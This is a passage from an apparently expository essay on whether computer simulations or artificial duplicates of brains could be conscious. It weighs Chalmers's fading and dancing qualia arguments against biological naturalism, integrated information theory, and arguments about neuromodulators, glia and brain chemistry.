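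He also distinguishes a program, which is an abstract set of instructions and causes nothing, from a computer running it, which is a physical object whose voltages affect one another. A critic therefore has to say which physical feature of the brain the computer lacks, and why experience needs it.

### Chalmers's answer to the storm

According to Chalmers, a simulation with the right causal structure replicates the organisational invariants of the original and only simulates its other properties. An organisational invariant is a property that a system keeps through any change that preserves its pattern of causes and effects, such as moving the system, stretching it, swapping its small parts for others that do the same job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

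Most properties fail this test. An aeroplane sitting on the ground can keep its internal pattern of causes and effects, but it is no longer flying. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if someone replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter. Digestion and hurricanes fail because they require particular materials, such as wind and air for a hurricane.

Chalmers argues that mental properties pass this test, apart from those that depend partly on the outside world, such as knowledge. This is fairly easy to argue for learning or perception, which we can define by what they do. For experience, he gives a separate argument. He imagines installing a silicon circuit in someone's brain beside a neural circuit with the same inputs and outputs, and a switch between the two. If the material mattered, flipping the switch might change an experience of red into one of blue. But the person could not notice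 the change, because the rest of the brain would carry on exactly as before. He finds it too strange to believe that experience could change so much unnoticed.

So the answer to the storm objection depends on premise 4. If experience is an organisational invariant, a simulation with a brain's organisation has experiences, and if it isn't, the simulation may be like simulated digestion. Hurricanes need air, so they aren't organisational invariants, but that gives no reason to think experience is one. That claim rests entirely on the argument from the switch.

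### What the noradrenaline program has and lacks

Suppose the program stores one number each for noradrenaline, astrocyte calcium, adenosine and synaptic strength. At each step, the processor uses these numbers to calculate the next ones. When a user raises the number for noradrenaline or deletes receptors from the simulated cells, the simulated synapse responds as real synapses did in the mouse slices.

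| Feature | Brain tissue | Program running on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| More noradrenaline leads to a weaker synapse | Yes | Yes, as a change in stored numbers |
| The effect depends on receptors on astrocytes | Yes | Yes, in the simulated astrocytes |
| Noradrenaline molecules bind to receptors | Yes | No |
| Each step acts on the next without a central processor | Yes | No |
| The system maintains and rebuilds its own parts | Yes | No |

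A functionalist like Chalmers holds that the first two rows describe what matters, provided the program includes everything relevant in the rest of the brain and its parts have the right causal relations. The number for noradrenaline is physically stored in the computer's memory, and changing it has the right effects. Searle's followers would say that the computer has only replaced the chemistry with symbols for it.

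Critics who accept the first two rows still need to say which of the other rows matters and why. Someone can be sure that the computer has no experience without thinking that the missing noradrenaline is the reason.

### Seth's case for life

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain keeps predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. On this theory, perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing those signals. Some predictions concern the body itself and help regulate it, for example by raising blood pressure when a person stands up. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation, which keeps the body alive.

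Each cell also maintains itself. Some spikes may protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a spike may be both a signal and cell maintenance. Living cells also keep regenerating their own components and boundaries, a process called autopoiesis, whereas a car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself. Seth links this self-maintenance to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes both as ways of keeping a system within its expected states. He thinks that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of, and that a simulation would leave out the living process on which experience depends.

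The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* discusses several replies to Seth. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that Seth's case needs two claims: that only living systems can have some feature, and that consciousness requires that feature. Critics doubt both. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain and produce itself, and Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

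Matthias Michel objects to the claim that consciousness requires these features. He points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that our bodies keep regulating themselves under general anaesthesia. This shows that self-regulation is not enough for consciousness, but Seth claims only that life is necessary. A radio likewise needs a battery, though it can have one and still be off. The more serious problem is that Seth gives little reason to think that experience requires these processes. He can explain why a living animal's feelings concern its survival, but this leaves open whether something with no body to keep alive could have other experiences.

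Like Seth, Godfrey-Smith (2025) supports biological naturalism, but in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* he doubts that prediction is the basic activity of living things. A male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises by staying in his den, but he would never mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they timed it well. Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action, rather than action serving prediction. If he is right, Seth can't use prediction to connect perception to the self-maintenance of cells, though life could still matter to consciousness for some other reason.

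Seth also concedes that what looks like an intrinsic property of living matter might turn out to be a pattern of organisation at a finer level, which brings him closer to functionalists. He thinks life would still matter in that case. But a functionalist could then accept that experience requires the organisation of living cells, and the disagreement would be about whether anything that is not alive could have that organisation.

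### Saad's biological requirement

Seth's claim is easy to confuse with the denial of substrate independence. Saad (2024) separates the two in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*. He defines the biological requirement as the claim that, given the laws of nature, anything that has an experience must have a biological state. He proposes focusing on this requirement when asking whether facts about biology rule out conscious AI, though he doesn't argue that the claim is true.

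The requirement is weaker than the claim that biological states are sufficient for experience, because an experience might also depend on other things, such as the subject's surroundings. The requirement is also compatible with functionalism, since Cao may be right that only something very like a brain could have a brain's organisation.

Conversely, substrate independence could be false for reasons unrelated to biology. In Saad's example, experience depends partly on how a system tracks the qualities of things around it, which is neither a biological matter nor purely one of the system's functional organisation.

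He also finds four claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 discussion of substrate independence. One is that neurotransmitters and other chemicals affect experience only by influencing computation, which is close to premise 1 of the functionalist argument. Saad notes that this claim is partly about which experiences someone has, whereas the biological requirement is about whether there is any experience at all. Even if noradrenaline gives human alertness a quality that no computer could reproduce, a computer could still have experiences of its own.

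### Integrated information theory and the hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, gives a different reason to doubt that simulations are conscious. It identifies an experience with a physical system's cause-effect structure, which is how the system's parts together constrain its past and future states. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) explains that the theory starts from a table of probabilities for moving from each possible state to each possible next state. The theory uses this table to calculate Φ, a measure of how unified the system's causal structure is. Φ depends on what the parts could do as well as what they are doing, so a brain could have a high Φ even while all its neurons were silent.

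When a computer simulates a brain, IIT assesses consciousness from the causal structure of the computer's transistors and wires. In brain tissue, noradrenaline acts on many astrocytes at once, and they act on the synapses around them. In an ordinary computer, the number representing noradrenaline stays in memory until a processor fetches it, and the same few processors handle all the other numbers too. The hardware can therefore have a very different causal structure from the brain it simulates. Seth notes that, under IIT, a network whose connections run only forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right physical feedback loops has some, whatever it is made of. If IIT is right, neuromodulators would matter to experience through their effects on the brain's causal structure, and a machine with the same structure would not need to be alive to be conscious.

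A functionalist can reply that the processor is just part of the link between the number representing noradrenaline and the number representing calcium. Chalmers allows one kind of link to replace another if it preserves how one state depends on the other. IIT also implies that replacing some of a person's neurons with a small computer could change their experience without changing anything they thought, said or did. Defenders of IIT can accept this, since they tie experience to a system's physical causal structure rather than to the functions it performs. Functionalists who find Chalmers's switch convincing will count this implication against IIT.

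*Does neural computation feel like something?* describes a simulated experiment that also poses a problem for functionalists. The researchers built a network of five model neurons with two inputs. A green light turned on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light made only one fire. The researchers recorded the voltages under green light, then played them back through a device that injected current only when a neuron's voltage differed from the recording.

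Under green light during the playback, the device had nothing to correct and injected no current. But it would have forced the "green" activity under any other light, so the network could no longer respond to colour. Chalmers's definition requires the parts to respond correctly even in states they never enter. A functionalist who accepts this definition has to say that the network stopped carrying out its computation, and that if the computation had produced an experience, an idle device could have altered or ended it.

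The article presents this as a paradox for computational functionalism. It acknowledges that IIT has the same counterintuitive consequence, but says this is not a formal challenge to IIT because the device changes what the system is. A functionalist can reply in much the same way, since the device also changes the system's functional organisation. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer IIT, although it could worry anyone who thinks only what actually happens in a brain can affect experience.

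### The demand for physical dynamics

Godfrey-Smith thinks that a conscious machine would have to physically realise the brain's dynamics, and that modelling them would not be enough. For example, a program can calculate the electric field around a group of neurons, and its numbers will rise and fall as the field would, but the computer running it has no field with that shape and rhythm.

Godfrey-Smith also argues, as Seth recounts, that replacing living cells with non-living parts would inevitably change how the brain worked and how the person behaved, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all influence neurons. That argument challenges premise 3, and functionalists can try to meet it by adding the missing influences to the description. His demand for physical dynamics goes further and challenges premise 4, because it would still stand if they succeeded.

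Functionalists will ask what the physical field contributes once the program includes all its effects on neurons. They can add any further effects to the program, and if there are none, the critic has to explain why experience should depend on the field. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) raises a similar problem for anyone who thinks that a computer could match an animal's behaviour and general mental abilities without being conscious. On that view, consciousness would make no difference to the abilities we usually associate with it. A critic could answer that consciousness makes subtler differences, but would need to say what they are.

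The same post argues that intelligent aliens made of many different materials have probably evolved, and that it would be odd if only we, or a few species like us, were conscious. This counts against the view that consciousness requires human biochemistry. It counts less against Seth's and Godfrey-Smith's views, because evolved aliens would presumably be alive and have rich physical dynamics.

### What intervention can show

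One way to test whether a system has a certain organisation is to change one of its variables and see what happens to the others. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, use such interventions to answer the complaint that a computation exists only in the eye of whoever interprets it. They set two conditions for any computational property that might matter to consciousness:

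- The property must not depend on labels. Renaming the variable for noradrenaline "rainfall" changes nothing about what it does in the computer.
- The property must belong to an organised system whose variables constrain one another, and interventions on those variables must reveal that organisation.

They illustrate the conditions with a small network that stores patterns as stable states. The network returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance, but a larger one pushes it into another pattern. A lookup table could list the right output for every input, but disturbing its internal states would not reveal this organisation. A recording of the network's activity also fails the conditions, because changing one moment of it doesn't change what comes next as it would in the network.

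Ma and Kanai say that external clamping can also make a system fail the second condition. Their account therefore seems to support the claim that the idle device in the five-neuron experiment removed something that may be necessary for consciousness.

The noradrenaline program would do better than a recording, because changing its value for noradrenaline changes the values for calcium, adenosine and synaptic strength, and deleting the simulated receptors breaks this chain. But passing this test in the program's variables doesn't make the hardware respond like brain tissue. Ma and Kanai compare this with a simulation of photosynthesis, which can get the relations between light, temperature and sugar right. Shining a light on the computer's chips still won't make them produce glucose, because that takes the actual chemistry.

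Ma and Kanai don't claim to know whether experience is like glucose. If it depends on molecular processes, a digital computer simulating them wouldn't produce it, just as a simulated leaf doesn't produce glucose. If it depends on a coarser pattern of causes and effects, we would have to check whether the hardware actually has that pattern. A theory might also require the parts to influence one another continuously over some period, which would rule out hardware whose interactions are too brief. Their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Ma and Kanai apply them at whatever level turns out to matter, but don't specify that level. They therefore think the dispute between biological naturalists and functionalists remains open. They also cite the philosopher Ned Block's version of the dispute, over whether the computational role or the biology that carries it out matters to experience.

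### Machines that are not ordinary computers

None of these objections to simulation rules out every non-biological machine. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* says that only machines could think, namely brains and anything with equivalent causal powers. Seth allows that a living system need not be based on carbon.

| View | What a simulation on an ordinary computer lacks | What might be conscious instead |
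|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain | Any machine with equivalent powers |
| Seth | Life | An artificial living system, perhaps without carbon |
| IIT | The right physical causal structure | Hardware with the right feedback loops |
| Godfrey-Smith | Physical brain dynamics | A machine that physically has those dynamics |

An engineer could build an analog device in which electric charge played the role of noradrenaline. Activity in the artificial neurons would add charge to a capacitor, and the charge would leak away over a second or so. While it lasted, it would weaken the artificial synapses through a slower circuit standing in for an astrocyte. The charge would be a physical quantity that affected the circuit directly, unlike a stored number, which has to be read by a processor. The device would not be alive, so it would not meet Seth's requirement, but it might come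 closer than a digital computer to what IIT and Godfrey-Smith require. How close would depend on how many of noradrenaline's effects in the brain the charge had to reproduce.

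## What counts as a functional duplicate of a brain

Premise 4, the claim that experience depends only on organisation, covers functional duplicates, meaning systems with the same functional organisation at a stated grain. It doesn't cover partial copies, such as a capacitor that briefly weakens artificial synapses but reproduces none of noradrenaline's other effects. Chalmers defends the premise by imagining a brain turned into a duplicate one neuron at a time. Some critics doubt that the duplicate would have experiences, and others doubt that we could make such a duplicate without using the brain's own chemistry.

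### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon duplicate of him has no experience. He calls it Robot and tries to show that this supposition leads to something unbelievable:

1. We replace one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny devices convert the electrical signals and chemicals that reach the chip into digital signals, and convert its results back again.
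2. We carry on until no neurons remain. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so each behaves just as Chalmers would.
3. The series runs from a man with rich experience to Robot, which has none. Somewhere along the way, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. If it stops suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
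5. If it fades, there is a system in the middle, Joe, with faint experiences. At a basketball game Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red, yet he sincerely reports bright red.
6. Joe is rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that Robot probably has experiences after all.

Searle imagines a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind while his voice calmly reports a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having these horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons and the chips are doing exactly what the original neurons would have done.

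Some real patients are blind and deny it, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients' ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe's works normally. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block disputes this and thinks it natural to say that Joe's introspection is failing badly. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a system with a healthy person's organisation must be healthy, which a critic of premise 4 has no reason to accept. Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap here, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone filled it, since something bizarre is plainly going on with Joe.

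### Dancing qualia

Even if every duplicate has some experience, a duplicate might see blue where the original sees red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because the systems in between could have intermediate colour experiences without being wrong about how vivid those experiences were. Chalmers therefore adds the argument from the switch.

Suppose a man sees red where his silicon duplicate sees blue, and we replace his brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different to be separated by ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. If we install a switch between the neurons replaced in that step and their silicon version, flipping it back and forth should make his experience of an apple alternate between two colours, yet he would notice nothing.

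Chalmers adds that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing. A critic can reply that replacing one dopamine molecule with another is a much smaller change than replacing neurons with silicon.

Chalmers admits that the argument allows differences in experience too slight to notice. He also admits that it doesn't rule out different experiences in a much faster or slower duplicate, since we couldn't expect a circuit from one to work in the other. He once thought this argument stronger than the one about fading, but Mogensen reports that he has since reversed his view.

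### Removing the chemical link

Both arguments need replacement parts that do everything relevant that the neurons did. The difficulty begins when we replace a second neuron. Chalmers says that once two neighbouring neurons are chips, we can replace the devices that passed chemicals between them with an ordinary digital connection.

Removing the first neuron's chemicals would be harmless if they affected only the second neuron. But if they also reach an astrocyte, a third neuron and the wall of a blood vessel, removing them would remove those three effects as well. The patient would then no longer have the same functional organisation, so the argument would no longer apply.

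The obvious repair is to have the first chip keep releasing chemicals for as long as anything nearby can respond to them. Chalmers's description allows this, because he keeps biochemical mechanisms at the edge of each replaced group. But the edge may include most of the group. Suppose that we have replaced a cube of tissue and that a modulator acts up to 5 micrometres from where a cell releases it. Only the part of the cube more than 5 micrometres from every face can do without chemical outputs. For a cube with sides of *L* micrometres, that part is

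*(L − 10)³ / L³*

of the volume. This is an eighth for a cube 20 micrometres across, 73% for one of 100 micrometres and 97% for one of a millimetre. So the digital shortcut mostly fails in the early replacements and mostly works in the later ones. Astrocytes make the edge wider still, because their own signals can travel further than the molecule that set them off.

By the end, no neurons or glia remain to receive the chemicals. The duplicate would still need to detect some chemicals, because a person's dispositions include becoming more alert after drinking coffee. Caffeine arrives in the blood, so a duplicate with this disposition would need something that detected caffeine there and produced the same effects as blocking adenosine receptors.

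Each early chip would also have to make or store the right molecules and release them at the right time. Block, quoted in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023), suspected that this might be impossible in real time in so small a space. He mentioned transmitters seeping into the fluid between cells, and gap junctions, channels that let many kinds of molecule pass directly from one neuron to another. Chalmers thinks that a lack of room would not affect the principle. He says that gradual replacement must be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary if experience depended on organisation alone in those systems but not in others.

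### Cao's argument from the brain's chemistry

Cao also argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's functions are interdependent, so they limit the possible materials more tightly than the simple functions philosophers usually give as examples. For example, being greyish pink is not one of the brain's functions, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate even though colour plays no part in how the brain works.

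One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and so can leave a neuron without a synapse. Studies she cites found that it spreads between neurons and changes how easily they fire, and that it carries signals from blood vessels to axons. A wire between two chips couldn't replace it, because it affects anything close enough that can respond.

Adenosine is harder to separate from the cell's other processes. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post sceptical about simulating human experience on a computer, quotes Cao on its links to ATP, the cell's fuel. Calcium waves travel between astrocytes by means of ATP. The adenosine that forms from ATP outside cells also seems to be a main cause of sleep pressure, the growing need for sleep. Inside a neuron, ATP is one source of cyclic AMP, which can alter the neuron's response to its next input in less than a second.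 A chip running on electricity would have none of these connections between its fuel and its signals, so an engineer would have to build each one.

Cao's cases also include astrocytes, which in fruit flies help control startle responses and movement along chemical trails. Glia also help keep neural activity within a workable range, and Cao points out that neurons can't survive without them. So halfway through replacing a brain's cells with artificial ones, the remaining neurons would still need living glia, and the artificial cells would be working in the same fluid.

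She counts internal changes among a unit's outputs because they alter what it will do later. A chip that produced the right spike now but failed to adapt as the neuron would have might pass as a duplicate for a few hundred milliseconds, but not for a lifetime.

A functionalist can reply that a duplicate could use four separate devices to do ATP's jobs, as long as their states rose and fell together in the right way. Cao notes that the philosophers Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett have defended multiple realizability by appealing to such compensating adjustments. But every added device has its own side effects, which may also need compensating. Whether all of them could eventually be compensated for is a question about chemistry and engineering that a list of ATP's roles can't settle. The list does make it unreasonable to assume that a suitable chip must exist because we can imagine one.

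Cao disputes premise 3, that another material can implement the full description, rather than organisational invariance. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar contrasts her with Block. Block thinks that biology contributes something to experience besides its functions, while Cao thinks that it contributes functions that nothing else could perform. Chalmers, who defends organisational invariance, similarly says that silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle if silicon can't copy a neuron's function.

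### Chirimuuta on practical medium dependence

A process is medium independent if we can define it without reference to any particular physical stuff. Addition is an example. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, thinks that this idea tells us little about brains, and proposes a stricter one. What a system does is practically medium independent if a formal description of it meets two conditions:

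- people could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material;
- the description is rich enough to account for everything we have observed the system to be capable of.

"Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of human resources. A mechanical calculating device with a metal disc passes, because a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. Artificial neural networks, as models of the brain, meet the first condition but fail the second because they leave out the chemistry. A description of every molecule might meet the second, but nobody could run it at the scale of a brain. Cao notes that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

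Chirimuuta also gives a reason to expect brains to be like this. If you signal with your forearm and only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If every angle counts, you can send many more messages, although the receiver will misread some of them. But this second code relies on how arms move, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so evolution favoured brains that used whatever their materials could already do, including their fine chemical details.

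She supports this by comparing energy use. A brain runs on about 17 watts, and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that computation is medium independent by definition, even when neurons carry it out. Chirimuuta answers that the definition doesn't establish whether brains implement a formal system, or whether anyone could implement the same system elsewhere. Even if a copy were possible, that would matter little in practice if it needed a data centre the size of Asia.

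The argument from evolution is less secure than the point about cost. Brains have to save energy, but they also have to keep working as temperatures change and proteins wear out. This favours functions that don't depend on every detail. In an earlier review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta herself compared such functions to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moving through it changes. She also accepts that neuroscientists don't yet know how much molecular detail they can leave out, and mentions a highly simplified model of cortex that performed surprisingly well.

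Her definition concerns cognitive capacities and what people could realistically build. A brain could be practically medium dependent even if a copy that took enormous resources to build would have experiences. So the argument is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever produce a duplicate, but it doesn't show that premise 3 is false.

### Timing, noise and small differences

Godfrey-Smith questions whether the phrase "perfect functional duplicate" makes sense. If an artificial part responds a millisecond late, or two parallel processes slip slightly out of step, the new system does almost what the old one did, and he thinks functional sameness only comes in such degrees. Chalmers has written that a perfect simulation would include any physical process that made a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith thinks a millisecond is a difference, though a tiny one, and that it would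 also be a tiny difference in experience if the process underlying the experience lasted a millisecond longer.

If every chip differs slightly from the neuron it replaces, the differences can add up. The timing of the patient's behaviour will change, and so will the precision with which he repeats an action. His experience may change too, slightly at first and then a lot. No one could then say that his experience faded while his organisation stayed the same.

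Chalmers replied in *The Conscious Mind*, and again when Godfrey-Smith presented these ideas, that neurons are noisy. A neuron never responds to the same input in exactly the same way twice, so its response varies within a range. A chip that stays within that range does only what the neuron itself might have done, and so it copies the brain as closely as the brain can reliably repeat its own performance.

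Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares only single operations. Neurons change as they work, so the rules they follow keep changing, and small effects compound over time. A simple example shows how he could be right. Suppose each step in a process has a random timing error of typically 1 millisecond, and a chip is also 0.1 milliseconds late on every step. The difference would be undetectable in any single step. Over 1,000 steps, the random errors partly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 32 milliseconds (the square root of 1,000), but the chip's lateness adds up to 100 milliseconds, which puts the whole sequence well outside the usual range.

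Chalmers could meet this by requiring that the brain could have produced the duplicate's whole history, not just each single response. An engineer would then have to remove the chip's constant delay but could leave random errors alone. Brains also have many mechanisms that limit the build-up of errors by pulling activity back towards its normal range. The duplicate would need these too, including the ones that involve glia.

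In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) make a similar point about digital copies of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. A weather simulation soon stops matching the actual weather but can still get the climate right, because the system stays within the same range of patterns. Likewise, a digital brain might soon think different thoughts from the original and still think like the same person. Klatzmann and Doerig don't claim to have shown that this is enough for experience, but they ask critics to explain why the lost detail should matter.

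Divergence between a brain and its replica doesn't by itself prove that the replica lacks experiences. Even two brains that were identical down to the last molecule would soon diverge because of their own noise, and nobody would conclude that one of them had lost its experiences. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his argument leaves open whether a computer could reproduce everything that matters much. But he has shown that functionalists can't appeal to exact sameness and must say how similar a functional duplicate has to be.

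### The choice of grain

If we describe the brain's functional organisation coarsely, many materials could realise it, but the description may leave out something experience depends on. Adding detail reduces that risk, but perhaps only a brain could satisfy a very detailed description.

| Grain | What a duplicate has to match | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | How outputs to the body depend on inputs from it | A giant lookup table could qualify |
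| Neurons | Spikes and synaptic weights | Omits modulators and glia, which change behaviour |
| Cells and chemicals | Also concentrations, receptors and the states of glia | Nobody knows which details can safely go |
| Molecules | Every interaction and its timing | Perhaps only a brain qualifies |

We can easily escape the dilemma by changing the level of detail partway through the argument. As Cao recounts, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suggested that multiple realizability often looks obvious because we describe pain loosely and brains in detail. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common when we describe them loosely too, and a detailed description of pain would probably also show differences between the species.

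Chalmers's own standard is that a duplicate must match the brain at a grain fine enough to fix how the system would behave. A reply that comes a millisecond later is slightly different behaviour, so the standard needs a tolerance, which it doesn't specify. The post *Is the mind a program?* requires more than matching behaviour. A suitable description must be simple enough to run on a computer, contain everything needed to predict its own next state, and capture every detail of the experience. The post argues that no description of the brain meets all three conditions. If we leave out ATP, we can't predict the spikes. If we include it, we must also include whatever affects how ATP spreads, then whatever affects those things in turn.

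Commenters on the post replied that even a laptop fails the second condition, because a loose wire can change what it does, yet we usefully describe it as running a program. They suggested that a description that predicts itself approximately could be enough. ATP's fluctuations might only add errors that the brain already tolerates. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the list of details must be endless, but it doesn't establish where the list ends. The zebrafish experiments show only that the list must include the noradrenaline pathway.

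Pelczar deliberately accepts the coarsest grain. He argues that any system whose outputs to the body depended on its inputs in the same way as yours would have the same experiences, whatever went on inside. Neuromodulators would then matter only through their effect on those outputs. His view also applies to Blockhead, a thought experiment in which a computer controls a human body by looking up each pattern of sensation in an enormous set of spreadsheets. Most functionalists doubt that searching spreadsheets could feel like anything, and they also want the inner organisation to match.

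Functionalists could also drop the requirement that a duplicate be exact. Pelczar, who opposes mainstream functionalism, already defines it as including the claim that systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar mental properties. If so, a slightly inexact duplicate would have slightly different experiences, and the millisecond timing differences Godfrey-Smith raises would be only a minor problem for functionalism. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes Godfrey-Smith as a fine-grained functionalist, for whom material matters in practice, if not in principle, because important functional details depend on it. On that reading, he and Chalmers would disagree mostly about how large the functional differences between brains and artificial systems are.

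The fading argument survives this change in a weaker form. If Joe's organisation differed only slightly from a normal person's and his experience had faded by half, he would still be badly wrong about his experience, and the small difference would hardly explain why. If his organisation had changed a lot, he might notice and complain, but his case would no longer be evidence about duplicates. So critics who rely on small differences still have to show that these differences add up to a large one, or that experience is unusually sensitive to them.

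### Mogensen's answer to fading qualia

Mogensen tries to resist the argument while granting that perfect duplicates are possible. He rejects the choice between experience that fades and experience that stops suddenly.

Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity. As more and more of a brain is replaced with chips, there is no sharp point at which it stops being a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some stage it is unclear whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience of the game or none at all, but he never has a dim, pinkish one. The series therefore never includes the case Chalmers found unbelievable, in which someone is definitely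 conscious but wrong about what he is experiencing.

This answer works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually, and that a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one is not credible.

It also requires a strong kind of holism. Suppose we replace all the neurons that handle vision before touching any others. If the rest of the brain could produce its own share of experience, Joe would hear and feel but not see, yet he would insist that he could see perfectly well. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that no part of the brain produces experience except as part of the overall pattern. He argues that this follows if a person's whole experience is more basic than its parts and is identical to a pattern of brain activity.

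Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, there is a neuron whose replacement ends Joe's experience. Mogensen offers them another comparison, in which someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Similarly, experience could stay vivid until whatever carries it had decayed too far to do so.

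If Mogensen is right, someone can deny premise 4 without believing in people who are wildly mistaken about their own minds. He illustrates this by assuming a biological view of experience, which he doesn't argue for. His answer doesn't depend on neuromodulators, since it would work equally well if brains contained only neurons.

### Electronic neurons in living circuits

Neuroscientists have already put artificial neurons into small living circuits. In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), Szücs and colleagues studied the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements. Some of these neurons, the pyloric circuit, normally fire in regular bursts. The team built an analog electronic circuit that imitated their firing and connected it in both directions to living cells through an adjustable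 artificial synapse.

When the living cells had lost their normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron restored it. This worked whether the electronic neuron's own firing was regular or irregular, which suggests that the rhythm can persist despite some differences in the components that produce it. The outcome also depended on the strength and sign of the electrical connection.

The electronic neuron exchanged only current with the living ones. It released no chemicals and had no receptors, so a modulator in the surrounding fluid could influence it only by changing the living cells connected to it. It therefore replaced a neuron's electrical role in one rhythm, which is much less than the neuron's whole role in a circuit where modulators strongly affect the rhythm.

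The dynamic clamp gets closer to copying a modulator's effect. A computer measures a living neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a missing channel or synapse would pass at that voltage, and injects it through an electrode, repeating this many times a second. In *Modulators with convergent cellular actions elicit distinct circuit outputs*, Swensen and Marder (2001) used the technique on the equivalent circuit in crabs. Two peptide modulators, proctolin and CCAP, switch on the same current, but proctolin does so in more types of neuron. With CCAP in the fluid, the researchers injected an artificial version of the current into two of the types that only proctolin affects. The rhythm became statistically similar to the one proctolin produces.

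An electronic device thus took over part of a modulator's job, as we would expect from premise 3. But the device supplied only one current, in living cells that kept all their other chemistry, and it was tested only on a rhythm in a crab's stomach. This result would not surprise Cao, who is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions but has doubts about copying everything a brain does at once.

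In an experiment Cao cites, researchers replaced glia in the forebrains of mice by implanting human glial progenitors, cells that develop into glia. The mice's synapses became more plastic and the animals learned better. So even living cells of the same general type, from another mammal, did not do just what the mouse's own glia had done.

Unlike lobsters, people can report what they experience. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who had simple visual experiences when electrodes stimulated the visual cortex. The electrodes activated the patient's own neurons without taking over any of their processing, so the reports show that an artificial device can cause experience in a brain, but not that a device can replace the tissue that produces experience.

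## Whether the identity of the molecule matters

Engineers who replaced a dopamine neuron with a chip could have the chip release dopamine. They could also have it release another molecule with the same effects, or replace the receptors as well and connect everything with wires. Whether the wires would change the person's experience depends on why dopamine mattered in the first place. Someone who thinks that the brain's chemistry matters to experience may have any of three claims in mind:

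- **The receptor claim:** dopamine matters because of the receptors it fits, which determine the cells it affects and how they respond.
- **The realizer claim:** experience needs a certain kind of physical mechanism, such as chemical signalling, even if a different mechanism could carry out the same computation.
- **The intrinsic claim:** dopamine contributes something to experience just by being dopamine, apart from anything it does.

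The receptor claim is compatible with premise 4, that experience depends only on organisation, because fitting a receptor is a function that something other than the molecule might also perform. The realizer and intrinsic claims conflict with premise 4 because they allow two systems with the same functional organisation to differ in experience.

Critics of functionalism need not accept the intrinsic claim. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, says that biological naturalists think what a system is made of affects what it can do. He says they don't think two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in whether they are conscious.

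### What a molecule does depends on the receptor

Neuroscientists took a long time to accept that neurons in the brain signal to one another with chemicals. In 1921 Otto Loewi extracted a substance from a heart whose contractions had weakened and applied it to a second heart, whose contractions then weakened too. But most neuroscientists still thought that signals in the brain passed electrically from cell to cell. They changed their minds only after 1952, when John Eccles, a leading defender of the electrical view, found inhibitory effects that it couldn't explain.

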